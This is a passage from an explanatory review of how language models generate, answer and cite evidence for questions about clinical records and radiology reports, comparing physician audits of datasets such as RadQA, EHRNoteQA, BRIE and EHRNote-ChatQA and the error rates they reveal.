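| GPT-4o, summary first and avoiding its words | 35.2% | 24.2% | 40.7% |

Under every prompt, GPT-4o wrote unanswerable questions more often than the physicians did. Telling it to avoid the report's words made little difference. The shares of unanswerable questions, 38.0% and 36.4%, differ by about six items out of 384, which could easily be chance.

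However, physicians decided which of the RadQA questions were answerable, whereas GPT-4o appears to have labelled its own questions. It had to quote an answer from the report or reply "Unanswerable", and its instructions strongly encouraged it to answer, with phrases like "Make every effort to find the answer in the report".

Some of the quotations GPT-4o chose are poor answers. One generated question was whether a feeding tube was correctly positioned in the stomach or small intestine, and GPT-4o quoted a sentence describing the tube's placement as unchanged since the previous scan. That answers the question only if the tube was in the right place before. For the same report, physicians had asked whether the tube was patent, meaning open, and labelled the question unanswerable.

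In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) give an idea of how often such labels can be wrong. They tested 13 more recent models against the physicians' labels in RadQA. With no examples in the prompt, the models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions and declined between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable ones.

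These two error rates push the measured share of unanswerable questions in opposite directions. If a model labels a share s of questions unanswerable, answers a share f of the truly unanswerable ones and declines a share a of the answerable ones, the true share is

u = (s − a) / (1 − f − a)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, f was 0.117 and a was 0.128. If GPT-4o had made errors at those rates, its 38.0% would imply a true share of about 33%. The error rates of all 13 models give true shares from 29% to 45%. GPT-4o was not among the 13, and its prompt pushed it to answer, which would tend to raise f and lower a. The true share is therefore more likely to be above 38% than below it, and the excess over the physicians' 26.7% is probably real.

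Bai and colleagues searched for answers separately in two sections of each report, the findings and the radiologist's overall impression, and their percentages seem to count question–section pairs rather than questions. Sixty-four reports with three questions each make 192 questions, and 3.9% of 192 is not a whole number, but most of the percentages fit 384 pairs. A question with an answer in only one section would then count once as answerable and once as unanswerable. The 38.0% would be 146 pairs, and anywhere from none to 73 of the 192 questions could lack an answer in the whole report. RadQA's figures seem to count pairs too, so the comparison with physicians still holds, but neither percentage is the share of questions with no answer in the full report.

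### Easy questions and hard ones

Bai and colleagues discouraged questions that copy the report's wording because they are often too easy. Their example is "What is the assessment of air?", with the answer "There is limited assessment for free air." A system can answer this correctly by matching words. A doctor who hasn't read the report would more likely ask whether there is any sign of gastrointestinal perforation, a hole in the gut. To answer that, the system has to know that air escaping through such a hole can show up in the abdomen.

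But a question in new words is also more likely to leave the document. Under the direct prompt, 84% of GPT-4o's questions without overlap were unanswerable by its own labels, compared with 21% of those with overlap. When the prompt told it to avoid the report's words, the figure for questions without overlap fell to 56%, mainly because it wrote many more answerable ones. For physicians it was 44%. (The instruction was also hard to follow. More than half of the resulting questions still shared a word with the report.)

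Even the perforation question is a borderline case. GPT-4o answered it by quoting the remark about limited assessment for free air, which was limited because the patient had been lying down for the X-ray. A reader can learn from the quotation why the image can't rule out a perforation, but not whether there is one. A strict reviewer would label the question unanswerable, while a lenient one would accept the quotation as the best available reply.

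Sharing words with the record doesn't make a question answerable either. One of GPT-4o's questions was whether the air under the patient's skin pointed to a problem with the feeding tube. The report mentions both but doesn't interpret the air, and GPT-4o labelled the question unanswerable. The catheterization question likewise uses a term from the patient's case but calls for an explanation that the document doesn't give.

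*Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (Lehman, Lialin and colleagues, 2022) describes an older dataset, emrQA, whose developers turned real physicians' questions into templates and filled the slots with medical terms that annotators had already marked in the records. This produced 455,837 questions, all answerable from the notes, but they were repetitive and full of copied words. Earlier researchers found that 96% of the questions in one part of emrQA shared key phrases with their answers, and that a 5% sample was enough to train a model.

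Harder questions made better training data for RadQA. Bai and colleagues trained a small question-answering model on GPT-4o's pairs and counted an answer as correct if it overlapped the physicians' answer in the report. Accuracy rose from 70.8% with the direct prompt to 76.8% with the summary and the ban on copied words. On questions that shared no wording with the report, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 72.6% when the question was answerable but fell from 94.3% to 86.8% when it was not. The model trained on harder questions was better at finding answers in unfamiliar wording, but apparently somewhat more likely to give an answer when the report contained none.

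The benefit also depends on the test set. MIMIC-QA contains questions about discharge summaries, and 98.8% of them overlap with the text. On this set, banning copied words did worse than asking for varied opening words. MIMIC-QA has no unanswerable questions, so Bai and colleagues generated extra question-answer pairs for it and discarded any without an answer.

Some newer datasets try to keep questions answerable from the record by requiring the model to give evidence when it writes them. The question-writing prompt for *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of multi-turn questions about discharge summaries, forbids questions that general medical knowledge alone could answer. The model must also give the note, the section and the exact passage behind each answer. A program can easily confirm that the passage exists, but it is harder to check whether the passage answers the question, as the feeding-tube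 quotation shows.

Clinicians have rarely counted how many generated questions a record can answer. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B checked 1,000 questions about 200 patients and passed 993, but the paper reports no human validation. Given the error rates that Sinha and McDonald found in larger models, this 99.3% pass rate is weak evidence that the notes answer that many of the questions. BRIE, another 2026 project, reports that 97.8% of its generated questions were consistent with the chart, but a question can be consistent with a chart that doesn't answer it.

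### When a question should have no answer

Clinicians often ask questions that the record can't answer. For a dataset called DiSCQ, Lehman and colleagues had ten medical experts read 114 discharge summaries as if they were taking over the patients' care. The experts wrote down every question that occurred to them, whether or not the record could answer it, and marked the words that had prompted it. For example, one expert who read that a patient had prostate cancer asked when doctors had diagnosed it and whether the patient had had surgery or radiation. The 2,029 resulting questions are short and informal, and only 22 of a sample of 100 matched an emrQA template.

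Many of the experts' questions probably had no answer in the record. An automated search of the rest of the summary and the patient's earlier notes found at least a partial answer to only about 23% of them. Lehman and colleagues then looked at 50 questions for which the search had failed and found that the record did answer 36% of them. If the other 64% had no answer, and the sample was typical, roughly half of all the experts' questions were unanswerable. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is well above the share in RadQA, which is about a quarter.

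DiSCQ also judges questions by nearly the opposite standard to PaniniQA. Its reviewers reject a question as trivial if the sentence that prompted it already contains the answer. A doctor taking over a patient learns nothing by asking whether the patient had a fever when the note has just mentioned one. But PaniniQA's questions are for patients, and a question about a sentence they have just read can help them remember when to take a pill.

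Lehman and colleagues trained T0, an older model, on the experts' questions. When an expert chose the words to ask about, 62.5% of T0's questions were satisfactory by the DiSCQ standard, compared with 80.5% of the experts' own questions. When a program chose the words, T0's rate fell to 41.0%, largely because more of its questions were trivial.

Lehman and colleagues argue that models need to generate unanswerable questions because question-answering systems have to learn to recognise them. Every question in emrQA has an answer, so a system trained only on emrQA would not learn to abstain. Lehman and colleagues had to add unanswerable questions to emrQA when they trained their own answer-finder on it.

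Templates can also produce questions that the record cannot answer. The dataset in *Generating Querying Code from Text for Multi-Modal Electronic Health Record* (2025) uses the same questions for many patients, so some ask about a test that a particular patient never had, such as a red blood cell count. The expected reply is then always "No corresponding information found." This works as long as the labels are right. A model trained on the data learns to withhold information if answerable questions are mislabeled with that reply, and learns to make things up if unanswerable questions are labeled with invented answers.

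A question prompt list is a set of questions for a patient to ask a clinician at an appointment. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) describes 486 such questions, which GPT-4o and a small Llama model generated from nine patients' laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines. The answers don't need to be in the record, but whatever the questions assume about the patient should be grounded in it and medically sound. Physicians found that some of the early questions wrongly linked insulin use to levels of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. In a later list for one patient, one question described a cholesterol level of 185 as normal and another referred to the patient's "high cholesterol". The second has some basis, since the patient had a diagnosis of raised blood fats, but the two together would confuse most people.

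The physicians rated 114 of the first 126 questions clinically valid, and all 60 questions for the same three patients after the researchers had revised the prompt. But the physicians disagreed when all three rated the same questions. Of the 120 questions in the second round, two physicians accepted 97% and 98%, while the third accepted 71%. These ratings also measure whether a question makes medical sense, not whether its assumptions match the record.

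Exam questions are another case where answers should draw on general knowledge. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The potential of LLMs in generating questions and answers with EHRs*, had eight models write medical qualification questions from admission reports. If the report contained every answer, the exam would test reading comprehension more than medical knowledge.

Hospitals also have staff who look for gaps in clinical notes and send physicians questions, called provider queries, about them. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, tried to automate this for notes that a model drafts from recorded visits. They first examined which facts were missing from drafts for 3,000 primary-care visits. About 47% of the missing facts were ones a clinician could supply in a few words, most often an examination finding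 that nobody had said aloud.

In one system, a model drafts the note or the billing codes, asks a question about something missing or uncertain, and updates the draft with the answer. A second model with access to the correct result plays the clinician. Over 21,309 rounds, the average effect was positive, but 9% of rounds made the output worse. In 39% of the harmful rounds, the draft or transcript had already settled the question, and the needless rewrite introduced errors. A provider query is therefore faulty if the source document already answers it.

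Another 23% of the harmful rounds began with a question that asked for more detail than the documentation supported. In 32% of them, the simulated clinician supplied a specific detail, such as a dose or a side of the body, that the source didn't document. A real clinician who had examined the patient might know the detail or say that they didn't. When a model stands in for the clinician, pressing it for a missing detail can lead it to invent one that ends up in the note.

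## Generating the answers that go with the questions

The model that writes a question usually also writes the answer, which is then treated as correct when patients read it or when it is used in training or testing. Faulty answers are harder to spot than unanswerable questions, which readers can often recognize by noticing that the note doesn't cover the subject. A faulty answer looks like a correct one, and few people check it against the record.

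Clinicians who audited the generated answers in several datasets changed or rejected between 1% and 35% of them, depending on the dataset. Much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted.

### Question and answer in one pass

The simplest method is to give a model a note and have it write the questions and answers together. Kotschenreuther (2024), in *EHR-DS-QA*, used this method to generate 156,599 question–answer pairs from 21,466 MIMIC discharge summaries, about seven per summary. The pairs were generated with two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They were meant to train much smaller models that could run on an ordinary hospital computer and answer questions about records.

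A physician checked 506 pairs, 0.3% of the total, and marked 28 incorrect (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 3.9% to 7.9%). If the checked pairs were typical, the full dataset contains between about 6,000 and 12,000 incorrect pairs. The true interval is probably a little wider, since pairs from the same note tend to share errors.

A pair failed if the answer contained anything made up or left out anything relevant. An answer to "What medications were prescribed upon discharge?" failed if it missed one drug, even if all the others were right. Kotschenreuther reports that most errors were incomplete lists like this. In other cases, the model said the note didn't contain some information when it did. Invented content was rare, but there is no count of it, so the share of ungrounded answers in the sample is at most 5.5% and probably well below that.

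The rule also counted a pair as correct if the note contained no answer and the model said so. Some of the 478 correct pairs may therefore contain questions that the note can't answer, which is fine for training a model to abstain but not for a patient's quiz.

Longer notes may have produced more faulty pairs. The physician rejected 23 of 441 pairs (5.2%) from notes of under 3,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and 5 of 65 (7.7%) from longer notes. With only five rejections among the longer notes, the confidence interval for their rate runs from 3.3% to 16.8%, which includes the rate for shorter notes. A different version of Llama 2 processed the longer notes, so even a real difference might come from the model rather than the length. The dataset excludes notes of more than 6,000 tokens because they were too long for the hardware.

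### Edited answers and wrong answers

Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *EHRNoteQA*, generated each question and its answer options with two requests to GPT-4. GPT-4 first read one to three discharge summaries for a patient and wrote a question, with a short answer and the reasoning behind it. It then received the summaries and the question again and wrote five answer options, one of them correct. This produced 1,000 drafts, one per patient. Three clinicians divided the drafts among themselves for review, so each draft had only one reviewer.

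The clinicians removed 38 questions, revised 206 of the remaining 962 and modified 338 answers (35%). They removed questions that were clinically unimportant or worded in a way no physician would use, whether or not the record held an answer. They modified answers to fit a revised question, correct an inaccuracy or fill a gap. Kweon and colleagues don't report how many changes fell under each reason, so the 35% can't be read as an error rate.

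Some of the changes can be separated by subtraction. Since the clinicians revised only 206 questions, at least 132 of the modified answers belonged to questions that stayed the same. But not even all of those were wrong. Kweon and colleagues print six drafts before and after review, and the correct answer changed in three of them:

- GPT-4 gave a patient's diagnosis on leaving hospital as seizure disorder and polysubstance abuse. The clinician changed it to constipation.
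- GPT-4 wrote that surgeons had repaired a fracture of the right tibia. The clinician's version has both tibias.
- GPT-4 described the treatment of a stalled bowel after surgery as nothing by mouth, fluids through a vein and an aggressive bowel treatment. The clinician shortened this to supportive care.

The first is a serious error and the second is a smaller one. The third looks like a matter of taste, and if anything the edited answer is less informative. The question about the bowel hadn't changed, so the 132 also include stylistic edits.

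The wrong diagnosis may also have come from the patient's record. The clinician kept "Seizure" as one of the wrong options, and GPT-4's instructions were to draw wrong options from the patient's own summaries. The question was about the second admission, so GPT-4 may have taken a real diagnosis from a different admission. The answer would then contradict the record of the second admission, even though the diagnosis appears elsewhere in the patient's record.

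An edit count can also underestimate the number of wrong drafts, because it misses those that were plausible enough for the reviewer to accept. Nobody else looked at those drafts.

Kweon and colleagues don't break down the edits by note length, but their tests of other models suggest that length matters. Nine models answered questions in their own words, and all nine did worse for patients with 3,000 to 7,000 tokens of summaries than for patients with up to 3,000. GPT-4 dropped only from 91.3% to 89.6%, while the small model Mistral-7B dropped from 73.0% to 53.8%. Writing reference answers requires the same reading, so a small model is a risky choice for long records.

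### Blanks left by de-identification

The notes in MIMIC have underscores where names and other identifying details used to be. The Llama models sometimes treated these blanks as content and wrote questions and answers about "Mr. ___". Kotschenreuther had already cut off the top of each note, where most of the blanks are. Kotschenreuther then replaced the remaining "Mr." and "Mrs." blanks with "the patient" and the "Dr." blanks with "the doctor", and deleted every question-answer pair that still contained a blank.

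This replacement makes the pairs readable but can make the questions ambiguous. If a note mentions a surgeon, a cardiologist and a family doctor, each becomes "the doctor", and a question about what the doctor recommended can then have several answers.

Blanks can also remove the answer to a sensible question. One EHRNoteQA draft asked which procedures a patient had had on each leg, "and when?" GPT-4's answer listed the procedures with "unspecified date", probably because the date was blank in the note. The clinician kept both phrases. In a working hospital, the chart would normally contain the date, so the same answer would be incomplete. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, reviewers deleted some samples because faulty de-identification had damaged the section headings that the answers were supposed to cite.

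*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) uses Stanford notes in which realistic substitutes replace the identifying details, so names and dates still appear where they normally would. The substitutes are false, but an answer that repeats one is still grounded in the document the model received.

### Extracting the facts first

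BRIE, the benchmark from Stanford, also has the most elaborate method for writing answers. Its questions are ones a doctor might have when admitting a patient to hospital, and the answers are in the patient's earlier notes. Cahoon and colleagues sampled 75 adults with at least 100 earlier notes each. The question-answer pairs that physicians fully reviewed cover 68 of these patients, who had 63,878 notes in total and a median of 400 each.

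The notes are too long for a model to read reliably at once, and much of the text is repetition that clinicians have copied from one note to the next. So the first step is to turn the notes into a list of facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the notes 20,000 characters at a time and writes down single facts, such as that the patient has type 2 diabetes, each with a date. If a note from 10 May describes something that happened "last week", the model works out the date. It then marks repeats for deletion, but keeps both facts when two conflict. In a sample of 25 patients, the final list was about a third as long as the notes.

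In the second step, the model receives the list and the new admission note. It writes a question, an answer and a word-for-word copy of the facts that support the answer. The note shows why the patient has come in, and so what is worth asking, but the answer may use only the listed facts. The model drafts 15 questions per patient and then selects ten.

PaniniQA picks an answer from the text before it writes the question. BRIE applies the same idea to a whole chart, and it also lets a reviewer compare each answer with a few dated facts before turning to the notes.

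The method moves some of the risk to the extraction step. If the model misdates an operation there, the answer will match the fact list but be wrong about the patient. If it misses a fact, the answer may be incomplete, and checking it against the list won't show the omission. For four patients the list was still too long for Gemini, so Cahoon and colleagues removed facts from hospital stays that were not in the discharge summary. The model can also fail to follow its instructions and write an answer that goes beyond the facts it copied.

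### How physicians judged the BRIE pairs

Fifteen physicians used 14 criteria to check the pairs against the complete charts, with two physicians reviewing each pair. They judged 92.0% of the 675 answers consistent with the chart and the other 8.0% (54 answers) not consistent. Because the physicians judged completeness separately, this 8.0% is closer to the rate of ungrounded or contradicted answers than the figures from the two older datasets are. They found 89.8% of the answers complete and 94.2% free of irrelevant material.

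The fact lists did slightly worse than the answers. Physicians found that 88.0% of the lists supported the corresponding answers, so about 81 did not. At least 27 answers must therefore have been consistent with the chart even though their lists did not support them. A list of supporting facts makes an answer easier to check, but neither a bad list nor the mere presence of a list shows whether the answer is correct.

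One of the criteria was "leakage", meaning that a pair contains information specific to the new visit that nobody could have found in the earlier notes. Suppose a patient arrives with a rash that only the admission note mentions. A question about when the rash began would leak, because the model that wrote it had seen the admission note and the model that has to answer it will not. Leaked details aren't inventions, since a doctor did write them down. A physician with the whole chart open might even find them consistent with it. They are ungrounded only in relation to the earlier notes, which are the source document here, and so they need a check of their own. (The paper also uses "leakage" for a different problem, in which test questions end up in the data used to train new models.)

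The two physicians often disagreed, differing on whether the answer was consistent with the chart for 41 pairs, on relevance for 32 and on completeness for 116. The paper doesn't explain how it combined conflicting verdicts into one percentage, but the 54 inconsistent answers must include every answer that both physicians rejected and none that both accepted. So between 54 and 95 answers (8% to 14%) were rejected as inconsistent by at least one physician, and between 13 and 54 (2% to 8%) by both.

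The 116 disagreements outnumber the 69 answers that the paper counts as incomplete, so one physician's objection wasn't enough to count an answer as incomplete. Cahoon and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disagreements over answers and attributed most of them to personal preference about how much detail to give.

They then filtered the pairs to make the final benchmark. Of the 750 pairs, 675 had two complete reviews. Removing questions that were inconsistent with the chart left 660, and removing those that were not clinically relevant left 550. Finally, they kept only the answers in which at least one of the two physicians had found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant, which left 508.

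Of the 508 reference answers in BRIE, 308 were accepted by both physicians who checked them, and the other 200 (39%) by only one. Most of the objections may well be about detail, but the benchmark's answers are "verified" in a weaker sense than a reader might assume.

### Comparing the audits

Every result in the table is a fault rate with a 95% interval. The last row comes from a smaller audit in which four other physicians checked alternative answers to some of the BRIE questions.

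| Study | Model | Source document | Unit | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotschenreuther | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One discharge summary | 506 pairs | Anything invented, wrong or missing | 5.5% (3.9–7.9%) |
| Kweon and colleagues | GPT-4 | One to three discharge summaries | 962 answers | Any edit to the answer | 35.1% (32.2–38.2%) |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All earlier notes, as a list of facts | 675 answers | Inconsistent with the chart | 8.0% (5.8–9.8%) |
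| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 675 answers | Incomplete | 10.2% (8.0–12.6%) |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 675 fact lists | Facts don't support the answer | 12.0% (9.5–14.4%) |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Facts from a set period | Alternative answers to 87 questions | Inaccurate | 3.5% (1.4–5.9%) |

The rows for Llama 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most comparable, but their rates of 5.5% and 8.0% can't be compared directly because only the first includes incomplete answers. Under Kotschenreuther's rule, an answer in BRIE would fail if it was inconsistent or incomplete. Between 10% and 18% of BRIE's answers would fail, depending on how much those two groups overlap. Gemini, the newer and much stronger model, therefore has the higher rate, probably because it had to combine facts from hundreds of notes, while Llama 2 wrote simple questions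 about one short document. The comparison can't show which model invents more, since Kotschenreuther doesn't count invented answers separately.

GPT-4's 35% is not on the same scale as the other figures. It also can't be compared directly with the revisions in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, where experts changed 1.3% of the correct answers and 5.3% of the correct source citations. Those experts were told to revise an answer only if it was at least partly wrong according to the notes.

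Some other audits report better results, but these need careful interpretation. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three clinicians reviewed 100 reference answers using the complete record from before each decision. By majority verdict, 96 answers were correct, one was incorrect and three were uncertain. However, the clinicians also saw which answer was supposed to be right, which may have made them more inclined to agree. In *TIMER* (2025), clinicians rated between 96 and 100 of 100 generated responses accurate without seeing the patients' records, so their ratings measure plausibility. A reviewer without the record would pass the invented 40 mg dose of furosemide in the earlier example.

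Checks by a model alone are weaker still. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes*, a small model passed 993 items, and the researchers later repaired at least 110 of them. The repaired items all passed too, but this gives little assurance that they are correct, because the original versions had also passed.

### Testing models against generated answers

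Cahoon and colleagues used the 508 questions to test nine models that were available in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many charts were too long for some models, so the team tried several ways of selecting which parts to provide. They gave a model as many recent notes as would fit, the latest 180,000 tokens, or the 50 passages that best matched the question in wording or in meaning. The two Claude models could also search the chart themselves.

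Another model split each response and each reference answer into single facts and compared them. Fact recall is the share of the reference answer's facts that appear in the response:

recall = reference facts found in the response / all reference facts

Fact recall is the share of the reference answer's facts that appear in the response, and fact precision is the share of the response's facts that appear in the reference answer. The paper's main text reports recall between 0.28 and 0.78, but its detailed results range from 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.7. In both sets of figures, even the best system left out at least a fifth of the reference facts.

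Omissions were most common when the answer was spread over several visits. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two earlier attacks linked to alcohol but left out two later admissions when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises during an attack, was normal. Everything in the response was true, but a doctor relying on it could easily assume that the new pain was another attack.

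When the model received only recent notes, average recall fell by 0.16 to 0.25 on questions where part of the answer lay more than 180,000 tokens back in the chart. Recall didn't fall significantly on these questions when the system searched the whole chart. Overall, searching by meaning gave about the same or better recall than supplying recent notes, with 69% fewer tokens. But no search method closed the gap on questions that needed evidence from several visits.

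Precision was lower than recall for most systems, so the responses contained a lot that was not in the reference answers. To find out whether the extra material was invented, Cahoon and colleagues searched the patient's record for each fact in the responses to 50 questions. They found support for 99.2% of the facts and concluded that these systems fail mainly through omission, not hallucination.

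The ranking of the two faults is probably right, given how large the difference is, but the 99.2% figure is less reliable. A model did the checking, and it passed a fact if any note in the record supported it, even if a later note contradicted it. A response can also combine true details into a false account. One of the paper's example responses contradicted itself about whether a bone marrow biopsy existed, and another mixed up separate admissions, yet many of the individual facts in such responses could pass.

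The error rate here also depends on whether it is counted per fact or per response. If 0.8% of facts are unfaithful, each response contains 20 facts, and errors are independent, about 15% of responses would contain at least one unfaithful fact.

### What a faulty reference answer does to scores and training

A test treats its reference answers as true, so their faults become faults in the scores. Suppose that a share e of the reference answers is wrong. A model matches a share a of the sound ones and reproduces a share r of the wrong ones. Its score is

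score = a(1 − e) + re

If 8% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 92%, because it matches all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A second model that matches 97% of the correct answers and repeats half of the wrong ones scores 93.2%. The second model ranks higher because it makes some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reference answers.

The model that wrote the answers and models closely related to it are the most likely to share those mistakes. In BRIE, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers and then had the highest precision of the nine models tested. This may be because its responses are concise or because they resemble the reference answers, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations. In EHRNoteQA, a version of GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and versions of GPT-4 also graded the responses and took the top two places for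 free-text answers. Human editing of the drafts reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

If a reference answer lists only four of a patient's five drugs, a response that correctly lists all five loses precision, and a response that lists the same four gets full recall. Incomplete reference answers are part of the reason precision in BRIE could be as low as 0.35 even though almost all the extra facts were in the charts.

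Some reference answers are correct and complete but are only one of several good answers. A question about a patient's earlier infections, for example, could refer to the most recent one or to all of them. Cahoon and colleagues generated other readings of 100 BRIE questions, and physicians accepted at least one for 87 of them. When the team scored each response against the accepted answer it matched best, average recall rose by 0.12 and precision by 0.14. Some of that gain is automatic, since the best of several scores can't be lower than the first. Still, one system moved from tenth place to fourth, so a ranking based on a single reference answer can depend on which reading the generator used.

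These problems affect the plan to keep BRIE up to date without clinicians. Cahoon and colleagues ran the generator again on patients admitted in 2026 and produced 1,000 new pairs that nobody reviewed. One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, had an average recall of 0.70 on the new pairs and 0.73 on the reviewed set, which the team took as evidence that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. The similar scores don't show that the new answers are right, because the same model also scored 0.73 on all 675 original pairs, including the 167 (about a quarter) that the filtering had removed as unacceptable.

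A small model trained on EHR-DS-QA will learn from some incomplete medication lists and some replies that wrongly report information as missing, with nothing to distinguish them from the good examples. Better questions don't make up for faulty answers. Bai and colleagues found that physicians' questions made worse training data when GPT-4o answered them than when physicians did, and adding more reports didn't eliminate the difference.

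## Answering a question from a record and citing the evidence

Patients and clinicians may ask questions that the record doesn't answer, so the model has to either find the answer in the notes or recognise that they don't contain one. Many systems also attach evidence citations, which point from a statement to the sentence or section said to support it, so that a reader can check the answer without reading the whole record.

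To answer a question from a record, the model selects the evidence, writes the answer and attaches citations. If it misses a relevant sentence during selection, the answer may be incomplete. When it writes the answer, it can add claims that the evidence doesn't contain. It can also cite a sentence that is in the record but doesn't support the claim.

### Citations that don't support the answer

Much of the recent work uses ArchEHR-QA, a dataset of 134 cases. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, took patients' questions from a public health forum and matched each one with a MIMIC discharge summary that could answer it, changing details such as "mother" to "father" where necessary. Reviewers labelled every sentence in an excerpt of the note as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians then wrote answers of about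 75 words.

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes a model's sample answer to a question from a patient with sludge in the bile duct. Doctors had recommended ERCP, a procedure in which they reach the duct with a scope passed down the throat, and the patient asked whether medicine could have flushed out the sludge instead. The excerpt from the patient's record describes the blockage, the stents and an antibiotic for an infection, but no medicine for sludge. The answer begins by saying that medication alone may not clear such a blockage, and cites the sentence about the first stent. It ends by claiming that the antibiotic "was not sufficient to flush out the sludge and stones", and cites a recommendation to continue the antibiotic for at least a week.

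The opening claim is medically reasonable, and both citations lead to real sentences about the right patient, but neither sentence supports the claim attached to it. A reader who doesn't look up the citations will probably assume that the note explains why medicine would have failed.

A model can also cite the right sentence but misstate what it says. In another case, staff noticed that a patient's oxygen was low and ordered a chest X-ray, which showed pneumonia. The model's answer mentioned "a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels", but X-rays can't show oxygen levels. For a man with a ruptured aorta, a model wrote that surgeons had operated to save his life after his heart stopped twice during the operation. The cited sentence does record the two cardiac arrests, but they happened during the operation, so they can't have been the reason for it.

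Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, warn their model about four common citation errors. The model may cite background sentences instead of the one that states the fact, leave out a citation when two claims share a source, cite evidence for a conclusion that no single sentence states, or cite a section heading. An automated check found 99.2% of the facts in a sample of BRIE responses somewhere in the chart, but finding a fact there doesn't rule out any of these errors.

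### Right answers with the wrong source

*EHRNote-ChatQA*, the June 2026 benchmark of multi-turn questions, measures most clearly how often a model finds an answer but not its source. It covers 967 patients with one to five discharge summaries each. Twelve medical experts reviewed all 16,072 question–answer pairs, with one expert reviewing each patient's pairs.

Half of the questions are about the patient's care, and each of these has a follow-up about which parts of the notes support the answer. Both kinds have five options. In the follow-ups, the correct option is the smallest set of note sections that covers every detail of the answer. The wrong options contain irrelevant sections, only some of the right ones, a mixture of the two, or all the right ones plus unnecessary ones.

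The table shows five of the 24 models tested. The last column is the share of patients for whom the model got every answer and every source right.

| Model | Right answer | Right source | Both right | Whole conversation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.9% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.9% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 17.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 88.1% | 70.7% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
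| Ministral 3 3B | 83.0% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 0.2% |

All 24 models were better at giving the right answer than at citing the right source, by 22.0 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer with the wrong source 10.9% of the time (98.3% minus 87.4%). MedGemma 27B, which was trained on medical data, did worse on both answers and sources than Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model built from the same base.

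Some of these wrong sources wouldn't mislead a reader. If a model chose all the right sections plus one extra, its citation still supports the answer and only takes longer to check. But a section such as the brief hospital course can be long, so naming it doesn't show that the model found the right sentence. Gemini may lead on sources partly because a model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the options, and the experts left most of the correct ones unchanged.

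Average accuracy was 8.9 points lower for answers and 5.5 points lower for sources on patients with five summaries than on patients with one. With more summaries, a model has more text to search and more admissions to confuse. But the conversations about these patients were also longer, averaging 18.9 questions instead of 11.8, so the number of summaries may not explain the whole difference.

An earlier mistake also seemed to make later ones more likely. Average accuracy was 83.3% after a right answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. A model's previous choices stay in the conversation, and the developers wrote some wrong options to fit earlier wrong ones. For example, a model that has picked the wrong reason for an admission may later be given an option describing the treatment for that reason.

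Some of that difference probably comes from difficult records, which produce several errors in a row whether or not one error causes the next. GPT-5.4's errors show little sign of compounding. If they were independent, it would correctly answer all of the roughly 8.3 questions per patient on the content of the notes for about 87% of patients, and it did so for 87.5%. The format also lowered smaller models' scores more. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters scored about 10 points lower here than on the single questions of EHRNoteQA, while larger ones scored about the same on both.

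Multiple-choice questions don't directly test whether a model invents things, because it must pick from five options. Every question also has a correct option, so the model never needs to abstain. The developers therefore had 23 models write free-text replies to 3,286 of the questions and used GPT-5.4 to grade them. Models that scored well on multiple choice also tended to score well in free text, with correlations of 0.95 for answers and 0.93 for sources (1 is a perfect correlation). These correlations don't show whether scores were lower in free text, since they would be the same if every model scored 20 points lower. They also don't measure how often models invent details.

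### Scoring evidence sentence by sentence

The sentence labels in ArchEHR-QA allow a finer check than whole sections do. In 2025, Soni and colleagues used 100 of the cases to test competing systems, each of which had to write an answer of up to 75 words and cite numbered sentences. Precision is the share of the cited sentences that count as evidence. Recall is the share of the evidence sentences that the system cited. The F1 score combines them:

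F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Strict scoring counts only essential sentences as evidence, while lenient scoring also counts supplementary ones. In the bile-duct case, sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, and 2 and 8 are supplementary. The sample answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Under strict scoring, precision is 50% (two of four citations), recall is 50% (two of four essential sentences) and F1 is 50%. Under lenient scoring, precision is 75% (three of four), recall is 50% (three of six) and F1 is 60%.

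Sentence 1 earns credit in both cases, even though the answer cites it for a claim about medication that it doesn't support. These scores measure whether a system cited relevant sentences somewhere in its answer, but not whether each cited sentence supports the claim it is cited for.

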